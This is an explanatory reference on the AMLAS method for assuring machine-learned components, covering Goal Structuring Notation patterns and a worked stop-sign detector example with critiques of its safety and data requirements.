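# Goal Structuring Notation Argument Patterns in AMLAS and How They Are Instantiated

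## Safety cases, Goal Structuring Notation and the six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method, developed at the University of York, for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough for the system that will use it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method as practical guidance, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it in a journal article. The method pairs a six-stage process, which runs alongside the component's development, with six argument patterns. Each pattern is a diagram of an argument with gaps that the developer fills with facts and evidence from the project. The completed diagrams together make up the component's safety case.

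### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument holds only under those conditions. For example, the same software for reading cancer scans may be acceptable where an independent clinician checks every result but unacceptable where nobody does.

Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson and colleagues note. Safety cases, like security cases, are a type of assurance case, which is an argument that a system will operate as intended.

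Machine learning increases the need for an explicit safety argument. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a safety requirement through a specification to code, testing along the way. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples instead of a detailed specification, so the middle step is missing. In supervised learning, these examples form a training set T of n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each label yᵢ comes from an unknown function y = f(x), and the aim is to learn a function h that approximates f. Training adjusts the parameters of h to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far h is from f.

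Nobody can check h directly against f, because the developer knows f only through the labelled examples. Testing every input is also impossible, since a single high-definition video frame holds about 6.2 million values. A low loss does not establish that the model is safe either, as Paterson and colleagues show with a road-sign detector. The detector might miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It might read a 60 mph sign as 30, or the reverse. It might read a sign correctly but misplace it, so that the car brakes on a motorway for an instruction meant only for vehicles leaving it. The likelihood and harm of each error depend on the vehicle and the road, and a single average score does not measure either.

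Machine learning development includes steps that older assurance methods never had to cover, such as collecting and augmenting data or choosing hyperparameters (the settings that control training). Because there is no settled practice for these steps, developers have to explain to regulators and others why what they did was enough. A safety case presents that explanation in a form that others can check.

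### The elements of Goal Structuring Notation

Safety arguments used to be written almost entirely as narrative text. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a case study on York's work from the UK's national assessment of university research (REF), records complaints that these arguments were unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. York researchers developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to address these problems. A volunteer group from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it, and the current definitions are in version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

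GSN has six core elements. The table introduces them through one small invented argument about a stop-sign detector.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (G) | Rectangle | A claim, as a sentence that is true or false | G1: The detector finds stop signs at 50 metres |
| Strategy (S) | Parallelogram | The reasoning step from a goal to its sub-goals | S1: Argument over lighting conditions |
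| Solution (Sn) | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Sn1: Daylight test report |
| Context (C) | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes what a claim refers to | C1: Description of operating environment (UK urban roads) |
| Assumption (A) | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left without support | A1: The camera lens is clean |
| Justification (J) | Oval marked "J" | The reason why a claim or step is sound | J1: Lighting caused most missed signs in earlier trials |

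Strategy S1 has two sub-goals. G2 is the claim that the detector finds stop signs at 50 metres in daylight, and G3 is the claim that it does so at night. The test report Sn1 supports G2. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs from a goal down to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of" and runs out to the contexts, assumptions and justifications. GSN forbids loops, so no goal can end up supporting itself.

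In GSN, drawing G2 and G3 beneath G1 means that the two together are claimed to be sufficient for G1. The strategy, S1, explains how that step works but adds no claim, so the argument would be logically the same without it. A solution makes no claim either, which is why its text is a noun phrase. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. A dirty lens would therefore undermine the whole argument under G1, including branches that never mention a lens.

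The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN documents what an author asserts, and that using it does not make the assertion true. So a tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. The group claims the more modest benefit that reviewers can find the step they disagree with and argue about it.

### The marks that turn a diagram into a pattern

Engineers reused safety arguments informally long before they had a notation for doing so. *Safety Case Patterns*, an early paper on the subject, gives several reasons why informal reuse goes wrong. The context of the old argument may not match the new system, and nobody can trace where a faulty argument has been copied. Teams also argue the same point in needlessly different ways, and good practice goes unrecorded. Kelly and McDermid (1997) introduced the idea of writing down the reusable part as a safety case pattern in *Safety Case Construction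 and Reuse Using Patterns*, drawing on the design patterns of object-oriented software. A pattern records the structure of a good argument and leaves the details to be filled in for each system.

GSN uses a few extra marks to show which parts of an argument are unfinished. Curly brackets enclose placeholder text, so G1 might become "{ML component} finds {sign type} at {distance}". A small triangle beneath the box marks the element as uninstantiated, meaning that its placeholders still need replacing. A hollow diamond in the same position marks an undeveloped element, which still lacks support. In the stop-sign example, G3 is fully worded but has no evidence under it, so it has only the diamond. A goal that also contained placeholders would have both marks, overlaid. Instantiation, the work of turning a pattern into a concrete argument, therefore involves more than replacing the bracketed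 text.

Other marks appear on the links. A solid ball means multiplicity, where the branch below it repeats, for instance once for each sign type. A label can give the number of branches. Without a label the number is one or more, and zero is allowed only if the label includes it. A hollow ball makes a branch optional. A solid diamond means choice, and a label such as "1 of 3" shows how many of the alternatives the developer must use. Version 3 defines choice explicitly because readers of earlier versions had confused it with optionality.

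An argument too large for one page is split across diagrams. An off-diagram mark is a shaded triangle on the top or bottom edge of an element. It shows that the argument continues in another diagram, which contains an exact copy of the element.

The last mark, the assurance claim point (ACP), is the one AMLAS relies on most. It is a solid black square on a link, or on an element that refers to an artefact such as a data set, and it marks a place where a separate confidence argument must give reasons for trusting that link or artefact. AMLAS keeps confidence arguments separate from the safety argument throughout, by design. In the stop-sign example, G2 covers daylight and G3 covers night, but neither covers dusk, low sun or tunnels, so both sub-goals could be true while G1 is false. If there were an ACP on the link between G1 and S1, the author would have to argue that the split leaves nothing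 out. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises against putting the square on the link to G2 or G3 alone, because the sub-goals support G1 as one indivisible step and the reader could not tell what the square referred to.

The AMLAS guidance appeared in February 2021, three months before version 3 of the standard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists both the ACP and the off-diagram mark as new. York researchers had already been using ACPs for years, so version 3 was standardising an existing practice.

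Under Version 3, a pattern should also have a written definition alongside its diagram. The definition should cover, among other topics, the pattern's intent, when it applies, the work that remains after it is applied and its known pitfalls. A finished argument should contain no pattern marks. The one exception is for highly repetitive arguments, where the author may deliver a template with a table of the data that fills it, provided that the template has no undeveloped elements and the table covers every gap.

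### From the 2020 patterns to AMLAS

York had published argument patterns for machine learning before AMLAS. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) presented one pattern for the claim that a model satisfies its safety requirements, with six ACPs, and another for the confidence arguments. They noted that a pattern can require evidence that the data is representative, but does not specify which documents and data sets would count as that evidence or how to produce them. They therefore added a five-stage process.

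AMLAS links the two more closely. For each of its six stages, it lists the inputs and outputs and describes the activities that lead from one to the other. The last activity in each stage is filling in an argument pattern. The letters in the table are from the 2021 guidance.

| Stage | Purpose | Pattern | Resulting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ML safety assurance scoping | Fix the system context and the safety requirements that fall to the component | Scoping argument pattern [F] | Scoping argument [G] |
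| 2. ML safety requirements assurance | Translate those requirements into measurable properties of the model, and validate the translation | Requirements argument pattern [I] | Requirements argument [K] |
| 3. Data management | Specify, gather and validate the data for development, internal testing and verification | Data argument pattern [R] | Data argument [T] |
| 4. Model learning | Create a model from the data and test it | Learning argument pattern [W] | Learning argument [Y] |
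| 5. Model verification | Check that the model meets its safety requirements on inputs absent from the training data | Verification argument pattern [BB] | Verification argument [CC] |
| 6. Model deployment | Check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the system | Deployment argument pattern [GG] | Deployment argument [HH] |

The six AMLAS stages are iterative. Verification in Stage 5 may reveal conditions in which the model breaks a safety requirement. The team may then have to rewrite its robustness requirements in Stage 2, gather more data in Stage 3 and retrain the model. It must then update the arguments from those stages to match.

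### The artefact letters

AMLAS labels each artefact (a document, data set, model or result) with a letter, and uses the same letter in the process charts, the text and the argument patterns. In Stage 1, the developer uses the system safety requirements [A] and descriptions of the operating environment [B], the system [C] and the ML component [D] to work out the safety requirements allocated to the component [E]. The developer then fills pattern [F] with references to these artefacts to produce argument [G]. Stage 2 takes [E] as an input and produces the ML safety requirements [H]. A reviewer who sees a letter in a diagram can look up which activity produced that artefact, which the 2020 patterns alone did not make possible.

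The 2021 guidance has 17 activities, six of which consist of filling in a pattern. It labels 34 items with letters, from [A] to [Z] and then [AA] to [HH]. Twelve are the six patterns and the six finished arguments. The project has to supply the other 22, which are requirements, descriptions, data sets, the model, logs and test results. The 2025 paper has 18 activities and 36 labels, and it changes Stage 6, so labels near the end of the sequence in a published safety case are best read against the version the case followed.

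### What AMLAS covers

AMLAS covers only the ML component, meaning the learned model and the hardware and software it runs on. Hazard identification, risk analysis and the setting of acceptable risk for the whole system happen outside AMLAS, which takes their results as input [A]. Hawkins and colleagues warn against using the guidance without the standards that govern the wider system. An AMLAS safety case is therefore part of a larger safety case, and an error in the system-level analysis carries over into the AMLAS case.

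AMLAS is also written mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into service. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that it may also help with other kinds of learning, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), particularly in the stages on safety requirements and data. The 2025 paper limits its scope more firmly, focusing primarily on traditional components, such as convolutional neural networks that classify images, rather than on generative AI such as large language models.

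## The patterns for scope and safety requirements

Paterson and colleagues fill in the patterns for Stage 1 (scope) and Stage 2 (safety requirements) for an object detector in an autonomous car. The detector takes camera frames and returns a box and a label for each object it finds. Their example follows one kind of object, the stop sign.

### The Stage 1 pattern

The pattern has one goal, four contexts, one assumption and one strategy. In the table, the stop-sign wording for G1.1 and C1.2 comes from Paterson and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrative.

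| Element | Content of the pattern | Filled in for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1 | {ML component} satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment | The object detection component satisfies them |
| C1.1, artefact [B] | {Operating environment} | UK roads, with the expected weather and lighting |
| C1.2, artefact [C] | {System and its architecture} | System and architecture report 2.04 |
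| C1.3, artefact [D] | {ML component description} | Takes processed video frames, returns boxes and labels |
| C1.4, artefact [E] | {Allocated safety requirements} | SR1, SR2 and SR3 |
| A1.1 | The system safety process has identified the allocated requirements | No placeholder to fill |
| S1.1 | Argument over development and deployment | No placeholder to fill |

G1.1 is the top claim of the component's safety case and links it to the safety case for the whole system. The claim has no definite meaning without its contexts. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Such models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity, so the description of the environment must include those criteria for the claim to have a definite meaning. For a cancer-screening model, the component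 description must list the permitted types and configurations of X-ray machine.

The system description [C] affects how strict the requirements are. If a conventional component provides a backup, the ML component may need to meet a less strict requirement. A human who can step in may have the same effect, although Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to over-trust automated outputs.

Paterson and colleagues note that each of the four contexts may need its own confidence argument, to show that the document is complete and correct enough. They leave these arguments out of the diagram to keep it readable, so a team that fills in only the boxes shown will miss them.

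Strategy S1.1 divides the support for G1.1 between two other patterns. The Stage 2 pattern begins the argument about developing the model, and the Stage 6 pattern covers its deployment.

### How the stop-sign requirements arise

Artefact [E] comes from analysis of the vehicle, most of it done outside AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues outline the steps for missed signs. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the engineers then work out how many frames must contain a detection for the car's decision software to respond. Finally, they use the car's top speed and worst braking performance to set the distance at which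 detection must begin.

A false detection is also dangerous, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, and so is a sign in the wrong place. The analysis ends in three allocated requirements:

- SR1: where a stop sign on the car's planned path is within 80 metres, the detector finds it in its correct location in 95% of frames.
- SR2: the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
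- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot recompute the 95% or the 80 metres.

### What assumption A1.1 covers

The detector could pass every test, and G1.1 could be true, but the car could still be unsafe because SR1 was the wrong requirement. AMLAS addresses this with assumption A1.1. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the system safety process is responsible for the correctness of the allocated requirements, so the full argument and evidence for it belong in the overall system's safety case. This division makes sense because the team training a detector does not decide how much risk is acceptable or how the brakes work. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a whole-system argument that could include this support.

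Because assumption A1.1 is attached to G1.1, the whole component safety case depends on it. A simple calculation shows how much the stop-sign case relies on this assumption.

SR1 does not specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together. Suppose a test drive passes 100 stop signs, each in view for 100 frames. A detector that finds 95 of the signs in every frame and never finds the other five would score 95% over all frames, but the car would not stop at those five.

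Even a high detection rate for a single sign can include a dangerous run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the same limits applied to a stop sign in view for 280 frames, the detector could miss it in 14 consecutive frames and still detect it in 95% of the 280.

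SR2 depends on the rest of the system in the same way. At 30 frames per second, an error rate of 1% per frame produces about 18 false stop signs a minute on an empty road. That is tolerable only if the decision software waits until several frames give the same result before braking, and the evidence that it does so comes from outside the ML component.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for this connection, the Integration Safety Case for Perception. It places a separate argument module between the safety case for the driving system and the one for the perception component. The module divides the safety claim by hazardous misperception patterns, such as a long run of missed detections, so engineers can analyse the car's movement separately from its perception. The stopped-vehicle example uses this template, so its limit is a number of consecutive misses rather than an average.

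Even with A1.1, the component team still has some responsibility for the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues require a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, which may reveal failure modes that the system-level analysis missed. The team must report these to the system's engineers, who can then reassess the hazard.

### The Stage 2 pattern

Goal G2.1 is the claim that the development of the ML model satisfies the allocated requirements. The argument has narrowed from the component to the model, a mathematical function with no hardware. Hawkins and colleagues point out that nobody can measure risk directly on such a function. Developers can measure, for example, how many objects it finds in a set of test images. Strategy S2.1 is therefore to argue through a second set of requirements, the ML safety requirements [H], which context C2.1 identifies.

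The strategy has two sub-goals. G2.3 is the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones, and G2.2 is the claim that the model satisfies them. Their logic is easiest to see if E stands for the allocated requirements and H for the ML safety requirements:

- G2.3: any model that satisfies H also satisfies E, within the defined system and environment.
- G2.2: this model satisfies H.
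- G2.1: therefore, this model satisfies E.

If G2.3 is false, a model can pass every test and still break an allocated requirement.

Translating E into H is difficult because people leave much of what they want unstated. A human driver or doctor fills in the missing detail with judgement, but a model's developer has to write it down. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the intention and the written requirement a "semantic gap". In their example, a detector must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this first becomes a requirement that the boxes it draws be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. They then give more specific examples, including a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is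 present.

In justification J2.1, attached to S2.1, the developer explains the translation. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the justification should also identify any allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. A response-time limit is one example, because response time depends on the hardware and cannot be checked by testing the model alone. The system safety process then has to address the parts that are not covered.

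G2.3 has its own evidence, Sn2.1, which refers to the validation results [J]. These results usually come from domain experts reviewing the requirements, or from engineers simulating a system that obeys the requirements and observing it in a set of operating scenarios. Justification J2.2 explains why the chosen method is good enough.

On the other branch, G2.2 has two contexts, the model [V] in C2.2 and the three data sets [N], [O] and [P] in C2.3. Assurance claim points on these contexts lead to the learning and data arguments. Strategy S2.2 divides the ML safety requirements by type. G2.4 covers performance, such as accuracy, and G2.5 covers robustness, which is how well the model performs on inputs similar but not identical to its training data. AMLAS always requires both. S2.2 also has a diamond because a project may need to add another type, such as interpretability, if it affects safety.

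Multiplicity marks beneath G2.4 and G2.5 indicate that the branch repeats once for each requirement. Each branch ends in a claim that one requirement is satisfied, and the Stage 5 pattern supports that claim. The number of branches therefore depends on how the developer has written the requirements in [H].

### The ML safety requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues translate the three allocated requirements into one performance requirement and one robustness requirement:

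- MLR1: the mean average precision for detecting a stop sign is at least 0.90.
- MLR2: the detector meets MLR1 across a listed set of operating conditions.

The conditions in MLR2 come from discussions with domain experts about what is known to impair detection.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
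| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

With these entries, C2.1 refers to MLR1 and MLR2, G2.4 has one branch for MLR1, and G2.5 has one for MLR2.

Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision because it combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes into a single weighted assessment of SR1, SR2 and SR3. This choice fits poorly with their own remark that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance. Hawkins and colleagues had also warned that relying too heavily on one measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

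Paterson and colleagues recognise that the limit of 0.90 needs a justification. They say that the developer must show that the three allocated requirements are satisfied, and that the limit should reflect an acceptable trade-off between them. Their example does not include that demonstration.

### Whether MLR1 implies SR1, SR2 and SR3

The test that follows is this reference's own reasoning, based on the standard definition of average precision.

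Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (Henderson and Ferrari, 2016), which Paterson and colleagues cite for the metric, describes the calculation. The detector gives each box it reports a confidence score. An evaluator matches each box to the real object it overlaps most, if the overlap is large enough. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 50%. The highest-scoring box on each object counts as correct, and all other boxes count as false.

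The evaluator then works down the list from the highest score, calculating precision and recall after adding each box. The results form a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under this curve after the evaluator fills in its dips. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all object classes. MLR1 concerns only stop signs, so here it equals the average precision for that class.

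Let R be the highest recall that the detector reaches at any confidence score, and let p(r) be the precision at recall r. Precision is never greater than 1, so:

AP = ∫₀ᴿ p(r) dr ≤ R

An average precision of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that maximum recall is at least 0.90. A detector that finds 90 of every 100 stop signs with no false reports, and cannot find the other ten at any setting, has an average precision of exactly 0.90, which meets MLR1. But SR1 requires detection in 95% of frames, so no choice of settings would make this detector comply on those test images.

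A higher maximum recall would not solve the problem by itself. Before the detector goes into the car, its developers have to choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Average precision covers the whole range of thresholds, so it does not show how the detector performs at the chosen one. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows that discarding low-scoring boxes can only reduce the area under the curve, so the metric cannot be used to choose the threshold. A detector with an average precision of 0.97 could miss a fifth of signs if its developers set the threshold high to avoid false alarms.

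SR2 raises a different problem, because neither precision nor recall depends on the number of frames in which the detector correctly reports nothing. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frames with one stop sign each, along with some frames that have none. A detector keeps a precision of 0.95 up to a recall of 0.95, so its average precision is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. At that point it has made 950 correct reports and 50 false ones. If the 50 false reports are spread over 1,000 frames without a sign, the error rate is 5%, five times the limit in SR2, but with 100,000 such frames and the same average precision, the rate is 0.05% and the detector passes easily.

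Oksuz and colleagues similarly present three detectors that have the same average precision but very different weaknesses. *Synthetica* (2024), a paper on robot perception, questions the metric's usual justification, that one more correct report is worth a few extra false ones. Because a robot may act on a false report and cause damage, the paper suggests exploring measures that give precision more weight. Such a measure alone would not suit the stop-sign detector either, because missing a sign is also a hazard.

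SR3 is stated in metres on the road, but IoU compares boxes in an image. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away, and the detector draws a box of the right size but shifted sideways, an IoU above 50% keeps the error below 0.25 metres, well within SR3. The error in distance can be much larger. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and the detector draws a box 10% too small in both width and height. The IoU is 81%, so the box counts as correct, but the car places the sign almost 9 metres too far away. To keep the distance error within 1.2 metres by this method, the IoU would have to be about 97%. A car that measures distance with another sensor would need a different calculation.

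Paterson and colleagues propose to handle SR3 by calculating distances from the development images. The developer would show that an IoU too poor for MLR1 also violates SR3. This is the wrong way round for a safety argument, since it would show only that MLR1 is no stricter than SR3 requires. To support G2.3, the developer would have to show the converse, that any detector that violates SR3 also fails MLR1.

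MLR1 therefore does not imply SR1, SR2 or SR3. In later stages, as well as using MLR1, Paterson and colleagues compare candidate models directly on SR1 and SR2, and test all three allocated requirements again on the deployment hardware. Those checks could catch a bad detector, but they do not make G2.3 true. The paper lists the precise definition of metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

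### What J2.1 and G2.3 would have to contain

The simplest repair is to replace MLR1 with requirements that follow SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately. Average precision could still be useful for comparing models during development.

| Allocated requirement | What MLR1 leaves open | ML safety requirement that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Recall can stop at 0.90, and the threshold is not fixed | At the deployed threshold, recall of at least 0.95 on frames with a sign on the planned path within 80 metres, with a correct location |
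| SR2 | The number of frames without a sign has no effect on the score | At the same threshold, a false stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames with none on the planned route |
| SR3 | IoU does not measure distance | A position error of at most 1.2 metres, calculated by the method that the car uses |

G2.4 would then have three branches, so each requirement would need its own verification evidence. SR1 should also have a limit on consecutive misses, but the system's engineers have to set it, because it changes the allocated requirement.

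J2.1 would have to include the source of the numbers. It should list the threshold, the minimum IoU, whether the percentages apply to each sign or to all frames, and how the car combines detections across frames. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such numbers for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a restricted area. A neural network detects No Entry signs, and the safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

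The network examines 12 images, and the software confirms a sign if it appears in at least six of them. The component therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each miss has probability p and is independent of the others, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Pai finds that the result reaches the permitted limit when p is about 0.124, and sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives about 5 failures in 100,000 operations, a quarter of the limit. So a recall of 0.90 per image is enough for this aircraft system, although it is too low for SR1, because the recall needed for safety depends on what the rest of the system does with the detections.

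The calculation depends on the assumption that misses are independent. Successive images show almost the same scene, so the assumption does not hold, as Pai accepts. Pai argues that it serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated images against all of them, including the limit per taxi operation. Checking that limit is essential. A network that missed one sign in ten, each time in all 12 images, would meet the requirement of 0.1 per image, but the component would fail 500 times as often as the safety assessment allows. Pai also leaves robustness and false detections for later work, and says that the requirements are too optimistic because they do not account for false detections. The method is therefore a useful model for SR1, but it does not cover SR2 or MLR2.

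An explanation in J2.1 cannot replace evidence for G2.3. If the developer kept MLR1 and validated it by simulation, the result would depend heavily on which detector was simulated. One detector with an average precision of 0.90 might miss frames at random, while another might miss the same signs every time. Simulating a typical detector would show only that the typical one is safe, so to support G2.3, the simulation has to include the most dangerous detector that still satisfies MLR1. J2.2 should explain how the engineers looked for that detector.

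MLR2 also needs its own justification. It has the same weaknesses as MLR1 because it applies the same metric in more conditions. Paterson and colleagues say that the safety argument must also justify the chosen set of features. The six features in their list give 1,728 combinations, and MLR2 does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each combination, for each feature in turn, or on average across all of them. If an average is enough, a detector that fails in heavy fog could still meet MLR2 because of good results in clear daylight.

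## The patterns for data and model learning

In the Stage 2 pattern, the claims that the model meets its performance and robustness requirements rest on verification of the finished model. How far a reader should trust a good verification result depends on the data behind it and on how the developers arrived at the model. The AMLAS Stage 3 pattern covers the data, and the Stage 4 pattern covers model learning. Both patterns attach to the contexts of G2.2 as confidence arguments.

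### The Stage 3 pattern

G3.1 is the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. Its contexts identify three data sets. Developers train models on the development data [N] and compare candidate models on the internal test data [O]. They do not see the verification data [P].

Strategy S3.1 is to argue through the data requirements [L], a written list of the properties that the data must have. It has two sub-goals:

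- G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
- G3.3: the data meets those requirements.

The diagram in the 2025 paper misprints these labels as G2.2 and G2.3. The numbers here follow the 2021 guidance.

The evidence for G3.2 is a justification report [M], which usually draws on expert review and statistical analysis. G3.3 has as a context the data generation log [Q], in which the team records how it collected, processed and augmented the data. Strategy S3.2 divides G3.3 by type of requirement, and justification J3.1 gives the team's reasons for choosing those types. The validation results [S], rather than the log, then support G3.3.

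AMLAS takes its four types from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of assurance methods. The examples in the table are based on work by Hawkins and colleagues.

| Goal | Property | What it concerns | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3.4 | Relevance | How well the data matches the system and its environment | Scans represent the X-ray machines in use in UK hospitals |
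| G3.5 | Completeness | How much of the operating environment the data covers | Images cover sunlight, cloud, rural roads with headlights and lit urban streets |
| G3.6 | Accuracy | How faithfully samples and labels reflect the truth | Labels mark each pedestrian at the point closest to the road |
| G3.7 | Balance | How samples divide between classes or features | Patient records include enough women as well as men |

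Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which concerns the data set by itself, from completeness, which compares the data set with the intended environment. A collection with 1,000 photographs of each road sign, all taken at noon, has balanced classes but is far from complete.

A dataset with balanced classes can still be imbalanced in some other feature. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure in which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

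### Why G3.2 claims only that a model is possible

Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. Training involves many choices and some randomness, so the same data can produce many different models. Some will overfit, performing well on the training data but poorly on new data.

G3.2 is the claim that at least one adequate model can be trained on the data. This is weaker than a guarantee that every model trained on the data will be adequate, which could not hold because a careless developer could always produce a bad one. Stages 4 and 5 deal with the model the team has chosen.

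Such a weak claim is hard to refute, because if training fails, the team can blame the training instead of the data. It is also hard to prove in advance, because only producing an adequate model would show conclusively that one is possible. The report [M] is therefore a prediction when the team first writes it. If no candidate passes the internal test, Hawkins and colleagues tell the team to revisit the data, the ML safety requirements or both.

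G3.2 still matters after a candidate has passed, because [L] also governs the data that the team uses for testing. If the team didn't require images with low sun, all three data sets may lack them, and a detector that fails in low sun would pass every test. So the team needs to explain in [M] why the data requirements are good enough for finding faults as well as for training. The wording of G3.2 covers only training, although G3.1 covers verification too.

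G3.3 applies to all three data sets, and Hawkins and colleagues expect each set to meet the data requirements. But Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because it should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. A good verification set could therefore make G3.7 false. The simplest solution is to specify which data sets each requirement in [L] applies to.

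### The data requirements for the stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements for their detector and suggest how a team might show that its data meets each one.

| Requirement | Property | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Relevance | The camera was a different one, but with comparable performance and identical resolution |
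| DR2: All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | The images come from Germany, so the team checks for irrelevant signs and removes them |
| DR3: Each bounding box contains the whole stop sign, even if something obscures part of it | Accuracy | Staff had training before they labelled images, and the team checked a random sample |
| DR4: There are equal numbers of samples for each sign in the Highway Code | Balance | The team merged some rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the speed-limit images |
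| DR5: Samples represent each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Completeness | The team counted samples by feature and added synthetic images of heavy rain |

All of this evidence supports G3.3. Paterson and colleagues offer no evidence for G3.2, and they list justifying the four data properties from a safety perspective as an open question.

SR2, the limit on false detections, shows why G3.2 needs its own evidence. Paterson and colleagues note that a detector may mistake a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign. None of the five data requirements specifies images of such objects, so data that met all five might not contain the examples the detector needs to learn the difference. A team could find this gap by listing, in [M], the data requirements that support each safety requirement.

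#### DR1 and the camera

Two cameras with the same resolution can still produce different images if their lenses, exposure settings or mounting heights differ. Hawkins and colleagues include sensor position in their example of a relevance requirement, to exclude images taken from unusually high or low viewpoints. The team also needs a test for "sufficiently representative", such as driving both cameras along the same road and comparing how well a detector performs on the two recordings.

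#### DR2 and the German images

Removing irrelevant signs satisfies DR2, but DR2 covers only the signs that are in the images. It does not require any particular UK sign, and even an empty data set would satisfy it. Ashmore and colleagues use almost the same example to define relevance, saying that a data set with only German road signs would not be relevant to a system for UK roads.

For example, British give-way signs carry the words "GIVE WAY", while the German equivalent is blank. Whether or not the team keeps the German sign, the detector gets no examples of the British one. It would first encounter that sign on the road, where it might report it as a stop sign, an error that would count against SR2.

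The rest of each scene also remains German. Traffic drives on the right, so many signs stand on the opposite side of the road from those in Britain. To support G3.4, DR2 would have to require images of the relevant UK signs in UK road scenes, or the team would have to show that the differences do not affect detection.

#### DR3 and the labels

Paterson and colleagues describe training staff to label partly obscured vehicles, which does not quite match DR3 because DR3 concerns stop signs. Their random check is more direct evidence, but they give no sample size. If a checker found no faults in 300 randomly chosen boxes, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the boxes were faulty.

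Perfect compliance would still leave a problem, because DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box. Suppose the labellers draw every box 10% too wide and too high, and the car estimates distance from the size of the box. If the detector learns to copy these boxes, the car will estimate that a sign 80 metres away is about 7 metres closer than it is, although SR3 allows an error of only 1.2 metres. If the same staff label the test images the same way, the detector's boxes will match the labels and the test will not reveal the error.

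Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease that shows how much labels can matter. The same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

#### DR4 and the merged classes

Merging the rare classes meets a weaker requirement than DR4, which requires equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code. Suppose the team wants 1,000 images of each sign but has only 200 of each of five wildlife warnings. Merging the five gives one class with 1,000 images, so the classes are equal, but each wildlife sign still has only a fifth of the images it needs.

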